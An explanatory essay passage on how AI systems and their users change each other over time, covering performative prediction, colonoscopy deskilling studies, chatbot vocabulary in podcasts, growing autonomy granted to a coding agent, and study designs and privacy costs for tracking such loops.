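Suppose people initially use an app for an average of 10 minutes, and each minute of use that a model predicts adds half a minute to that baseline. As the model is retrained on actual use, its predictions approach 20 minutes, where retraining changes nothing because 10 + 0.5 × 20 = 20. The error shrinks almost to zero, so anyone monitoring accuracy would report a success, even though people have doubled the time they spend with the app. Monitoring accuracy would reveal a problem only if people reacted much more strongly. If each predicted minute added 1.2 minutes of use, the actual average would go from 10 to 22 to 36.4 minutes and keep rising, and the error would grow every time.

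A stable model may not have the smallest possible error either. Suppose 70% of a group would answer yes to a question if nobody made a prediction, and predictions raise that share slightly. In one version of a coin-tossing example from Perdomo and colleagues, the stable model predicts 75%, and 75% say yes. A model that predicts 83% has a lower average squared error, even though only 77% say yes, because people's answers have become more uniform and easier to predict. A company that cared only about long-run error would therefore have a reason to make its users more predictable.

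*Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) describes predictors that shape the data and still make predictions that no efficient test can distinguish from real outcomes. It then considers whether such predictors are of any value, since their accuracy alone doesn't show that they are.

The framework has two limitations that matter for social impact. *Evaluating and Correcting Performative Effects of Decision Support Systems* (2024) points out that the framework has no case in which nobody deploys a model, so it cannot define the effect of deployment. In the invented example, a prediction of zero still comes from an app that people have on their phones. Perdomo and colleagues also assume that the same model produces the same population whenever a company deploys it. But people learn, so in 2023 they may copy a word that a chatbot uses often, and in 2025 they may avoid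 it.

### Doctors who work with and without AI

Researchers have rarely observed a whole loop, but they have seen people change after starting to use AI. The most discussed case concerns endoscopists, doctors who perform colonoscopies, using a camera to examine the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Their detection rate is the share of colonoscopies in which they find at least one adenoma.

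*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) covers four Polish centres that introduced an AI system in late 2021 to mark possible growths on the screen. The centres switched the system on or off according to the date, so the researchers could see how doctors who were used to it performed without it. They compared 795 colonoscopies from the three months before the system arrived with 648 unassisted ones from the three months after. The detection rate fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The 19 doctors had an average of almost 28 years' experience.

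Several other explanations could account for the fall. Poland suspended its bowel-cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022, so the centres could take more patients from their waiting lists, and the total number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382. Zhou (2025) argues in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* that the patients may have differed in ways the researchers could not adjust for. Doctors may also have spent less time inspecting the bowel, which the study did not record. The largest falls occurred at the two centres that started with the highest rates, which could partly be a return to normal after an unusually good period. The number of advanced adenomas found per colonoscopy hardly changed.

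Even if AI was responsible, three months seems a short time for such experienced doctors to lose a skill. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that people who rely on AI become less motivated and less focused without it. That explanation fits the timing better than forgetting does, and the effect would probably be easier to reverse.

A Norwegian trial found no lasting decline. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. Yuichi Mori had also worked on the Polish study. The table shows how often the doctors found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more.

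| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The differences between the first and last phases were not significant for either group. But the confidence interval for the experienced doctors includes a fall of about 5 points, nearly as large as the Polish one. The inexperienced doctors also had more than a year of extra practice by the last phase, so ordinary learning could have hidden some loss of skill.

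Both results could be correct. The researchers measured the Polish doctors' unassisted work while those doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it altogether. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any decline may disappear once the AI is removed.

Studies in other settings are also fairly reassuring. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura and colleagues, 2025) followed doctors at one Japanese centre for three years, with AI in half of the examination rooms, and found that detection without AI did not decline. An accompanying editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, calls this the first robust evidence against deskilling but notes that the research team included developers of the AI system. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025)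 found that doctors who had trained with AI did better in later independent work, but it covered only six doctors. The Polish finding is weak evidence that AI makes doctors worse, though it is a good reason to run a larger trial.

These studies all examined how AI affected doctors, but none examined whether the doctors' behaviour changed the AI in turn. A feedback loop would form if a manufacturer trained its next system on examinations by doctors who had become less attentive.

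### Chatbot vocabulary in human speech

The evidence on vocabulary comes closer to showing co-evolution, because both people and models changed. Early versions of ChatGPT used words such as "delve", "boast" and "meticulous" far more often than people did. These words soon became more common in scientific papers, but a researcher may have pasted in a chatbot's sentence without adopting its vocabulary.

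Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*, therefore looked at speech. In the current version of the study, they transcribed podcasts and used a classifier to keep only spontaneous conversation, which left 824,634 episodes. For each word that ChatGPT uses especially often, they built a "synthetic control", a weighted mixture of other words whose combined frequency matched that word's before ChatGPT's release. The mixture estimates how common the word would have become without ChatGPT, under an assumption similar to parallel trends.

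In science and technology podcasts, "delve" was about 44% more common than its synthetic control 13 to 18 months after ChatGPT's release (95% confidence interval 22% to 63%). The increase was about 30% in education and business podcasts, though the education result could be due to chance. In sports podcasts, the word became slightly less common. Of the 36 words most characteristic of ChatGPT, 28 became more common, 13 of them clearly so. When the researchers repeated the analysis with 28 earlier dates in place of the release date, they found no comparable rise.

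They also tested whether a chatbot can change people's vocabulary directly. In a picture-guessing game, 496 people talked to a chatbot that used one of two synonyms at random, such as "mug" instead of "cup". After a three-minute distraction, the participants described new pictures aloud. They used the chatbot's word 58% of the time and the alternative 23% of the time, and only 15 people had noticed anything about the chatbot's choice of words. Because the words were assigned at random, this is good evidence that the chatbot's vocabulary affected theirs, but only over a few minutes.

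In *Model Misalignment and Language Change*, Anderson, Galpin and Juzek (2025) partly replicated the podcast result with 22 million words from 17 conversational podcasts. Twenty words associated with AI became about 23% more common overall, while the frequency of their synonyms barely changed. But "delve" occurred only about 30 times before 2022 and 50 times afterwards, too few for a significant difference, and "realm" and "crucial" became less common. "Align" became more common, perhaps because people were talking about aligning AI with human values. Anderson and colleagues also note that many of these words were already becoming more common before ChatGPT, so it may have amplified an existing trend.

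Then the trend reversed. By the last six months of the data, ending in April 2026, "delve" had fallen to 15% below its synthetic control in science and technology podcasts and 35% below it in a general sample. Yakura and colleagues say this happened because people learned that the word was a sign of AI writing and began to avoid it, and because OpenAI's newer models used it much less.

Avoidance could explain why the use of "delve" in speech fell below its pre-ChatGPT level instead of just returning to it, but so could the influence of newer models, which use the word even less than people did before ChatGPT. The podcast data cannot separate the two explanations. "Boast", "meticulous" and "showcase", which attracted less attention, have stayed more common.

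The experiment matters mainly for what it suggests about monitoring, since a few fashionable words do little harm. Nearly all the participants adopted or resisted the chatbot's words without noticing the pattern, so a survey question about whether AI had changed the way they spoke would not have revealed the effect.

### Programmers who give coding agents more freedom

Anthropic's Claude Code can edit files and run commands. By default, it asks permission before each action, but users can let it proceed without asking. New users did this in about 20% of sessions, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. After about 750 sessions, the share was more than 40%, according to jc-aiwiki, a website that summarises Anthropic's study.

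Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, with the rate rising from 5% to about 9%. They may stop checking every step and instead step in when they see signs of trouble. They could also be setting harder tasks, in which more goes wrong.

Claude also began to work for longer without stopping. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the longest 0.1% of its work stretches grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes, while the typical stretch stayed at about 45 seconds. The increase was smooth across model releases, so better models alone probably don't explain it. The Decoder lists as possible causes that experienced users trusted Claude more, that they set it more ambitious tasks, and that the product improved.

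The change in permissions was gradual too, and Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) takes this as a sign of "a steady accumulation of trust". That is plausible, but Anthropic acknowledges that part of the change may come from people adjusting the settings to their preferences as they get to know the product, since Claude Code asks for approval by default.

The figures could rise even if nobody changed. Suppose that 20 of 100 new users let Claude work freely and 80 do not. If 16 of the first group and 24 of the second are still using it months later, the share who let it work freely has risen from 20% to 40%. The risk of this kind of selection is considerable because the analysis covered people who had joined after 19 September 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions by the time of the report in February had averaged about five a day.

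Following the same accounts from their first session would show whether individuals changed. A later analysis by Anthropic covered about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from 235,000 people, an average of fewer than two each. That sample is useful for describing how people use the tool in general but of little use for tracking how any one person changes.

Anthropic's response would complete this loop. If the company sees that experienced users rarely want to approve each step, it may design the next version to ask less often. New users would then start by giving the system a level of freedom that earlier users took months to grant. Their behaviour on the first day would look like trust, even though they had only accepted the default.

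### Why these changes escape monitoring

Slow changes are easiest to miss when everyone in the comparison has already changed. In the Polish centres, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of colonoscopies with AI and 22.4% without it over the same three months. A trial that began then would show AI improving detection by 2.9 percentage points. But the same doctors had found adenomas in 28.4% of colonoscopies before the AI arrived, so both groups were below the original level. Randomly assigning patients would not reveal this decline, because the doctors had already changed. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that such declines may have inflated the apparent benefits of AI in earlier randomised trials. Zhou replies that this is hard to judge without knowing whether the doctors in each trial's comparison group had used AI before.

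Researchers who study language have lost a baseline too. Before ChatGPT, they could assume that a person had written any text they collected. In *Where Language-Model Vocabulary Rose on Stack Exchange*, Liu (2026) examined 3.8 million answers on a network of question-and-answer websites. Words that AI models overuse became about 14% more frequent than their earlier trend predicted. On the third of the sites where people edited their answers least, the frequency of these words rose about 29% relative to similar words, and on the most edited third it did not rise. People on the heavily edited sites may have used AI less, or they may have removed the words it overuses. Nobody recorded which answers involved AI, so researchers cannot separate the two explanations.

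In a feedback loop, people who leave a service disappear from the training data as well as the usage logs. A companion app that retrains on its remaining users will suit them better and better, and others may then find it less appealing and leave too.

People's standards may also change with their behaviour. A user who talks to a chatbot for an hour a day may call that normal if her friends do the same, even if she would have found it alarming three years earlier. Professional standards can shift in the same way. A hospital that compared each doctor only with colleagues would miss a decline that they all shared. American endoscopists, however, have a fixed target of 35% for adenoma detection, according to Zhou, and a shared decline would show up against it.

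Finally, software updates can make earlier and later measurements incomparable. Yakura and colleagues noticed that the word "um" suddenly became more common in YouTube's transcripts around May 2020. This was probably because YouTube had switched to software that transcribed hesitations, not because people had begun to hesitate more. The researchers therefore transcribed every podcast themselves with one fixed model.

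The thing being measured can change as well as the instrument. *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (2026) found that the use of "delve" in scientific papers peaked in 2024 and fell sharply in 2025, while the use of hundreds of other words kept rising. Someone tracking AI's influence with a word list from 2023 might conclude that it was fading. The rise in disempowerment potential among rated Claude conversations is hard to interpret for a similar reason.

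### Study designs that can follow a loop

Pedreschi and colleagues argue that researchers need data from every round of a feedback loop on what the system recommended, how people reacted, and how the company retrained the system on those reactions. Most studies have data only on how people reacted. No single study design supplies all three, but researchers can combine several.

| Design | What it adds | Main cost | Privacy risk |
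|---|---|---|---|
| Panel begun before adoption | Each person's own starting point | Years of work, with dropouts | High, because records accumulate |
| Preserved comparison group | An estimate of what would have happened without a change | Some people go without a useful tool | Fairly low |
| Fixed test set | The same task for every person or model version | Tests become familiar and need replacing | Low |
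| Log of version changes | The date and nature of each update | Very little | Almost none |
| Repeated interviews | Reasons for a change, and signs that standards have moved | Interviewers' time | High, because people speak candidly |

A panel is a group of people whom researchers question or observe repeatedly. Researchers can no longer start one that predates chatbots, but they could still start one before a school adopts an AI tutor or a company gives its chatbot a long-term memory. According to Anderson and colleagues, researchers studying language would have to track individual speakers, record how much AI-written text they encounter and how they use AI themselves, and follow their word choice over the years.

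Keeping a comparison group would have exposed the problem in the invented companion app. If the company had left a random 5% of users without reminders, their average would have stayed at 10 minutes while everyone else's approached 20. The comparison group has to be made up of people whose behaviour the system might change. In the Polish and Japanese studies, some patients were examined without AI, but by doctors who also worked with it. A better comparison would have included doctors who never used it.

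Withholding a tool from a comparison group can harm people. In the Norwegian trial, inexperienced doctors found polyps more often with AI, so doctors working without it might have missed some. A comparison group is easier to justify while the benefit is uncertain, or when researchers are testing something with no obvious benefit to users, such as reminders. The comparison also becomes less informative over time. People who don't receive the reminders may still spend more time on the app because their friends do.

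Researchers can repeat fixed tests on people, as they do with prompt audits of AI systems. For example, endoscopists could look for growths in the same recorded colonoscopies every year without AI. This would remove differences between patients, which were the main weakness of the Polish study. Zhou describes how researchers have already used recorded colonoscopies to study doctors' eye movements, which covered less distance when AI was on. However, a doctor who knows she is being tested may concentrate harder than usual. The test would therefore be better at detecting lost skill than lost attention, so researchers would also need figures from routine work.

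The log of version changes should come first because it takes little effort and makes every other record easier to interpret. It should cover changes to the model, the default settings and the measurement software. When researchers replace a classifier, they can run the old and new versions on the same conversations for a month to see how much of any measured change comes from the new classifier.

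Interviews can explain why people changed their behavior, while logs show only when they did. If Anthropic asked the same 40 programmers every six months why they had changed their permission settings, it could learn whether they trusted Claude more, had grown tired of clicking through prompts, or had a manager who expected them to work faster. Interviewers can also reduce the problem of shifting standards by asking about specific events, such as the last time someone discussed a worry with a friend.

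### The price of a long memory

Long studies take a lot of time and effort even when they are small. Pedersen and colleagues needed more than three and a half years to take 13 endoscopists through three phases, and three of the seven inexperienced doctors performed no more than 25 colonoscopies in the last phase. Panels also lose members over time. If 10% of the remaining members drop out at each half-yearly round, 35% will be left after five years, so researchers who want to finish with 1,000 people must start with about 2,900. The real losses could be much higher, as they were in the survey of Character.AI users.

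The privacy risk grows as a panel continues. One conversation about a divorce may not identify anyone, but five years of conversations, linked to health records and employers' names, almost certainly would. The Norwegian study relied on a national registry that links each colonoscopy to a patient and a doctor through an anonymous number. Patients receive written information and can opt out, and the doctors gave their consent. These safeguards work for a few medical facts about each examination, but they would protect chatbot histories much less, because the text itself can reveal who someone is.

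If researchers deleted the conversations and kept only scores, such as the number of times a person sought reassurance each month, they could not later apply a better measure or check whether an old classifier had been wrong. Yakura and colleagues could correct for a change in transcription software only because the original recordings still existed. A reasonable compromise would be to keep full conversations only for a small, paid panel whose members can withdraw and have their data deleted, and to keep aggregate figures for everyone else. Comparing the panel with the aggregates would also show how far its members differ from ordinary users.
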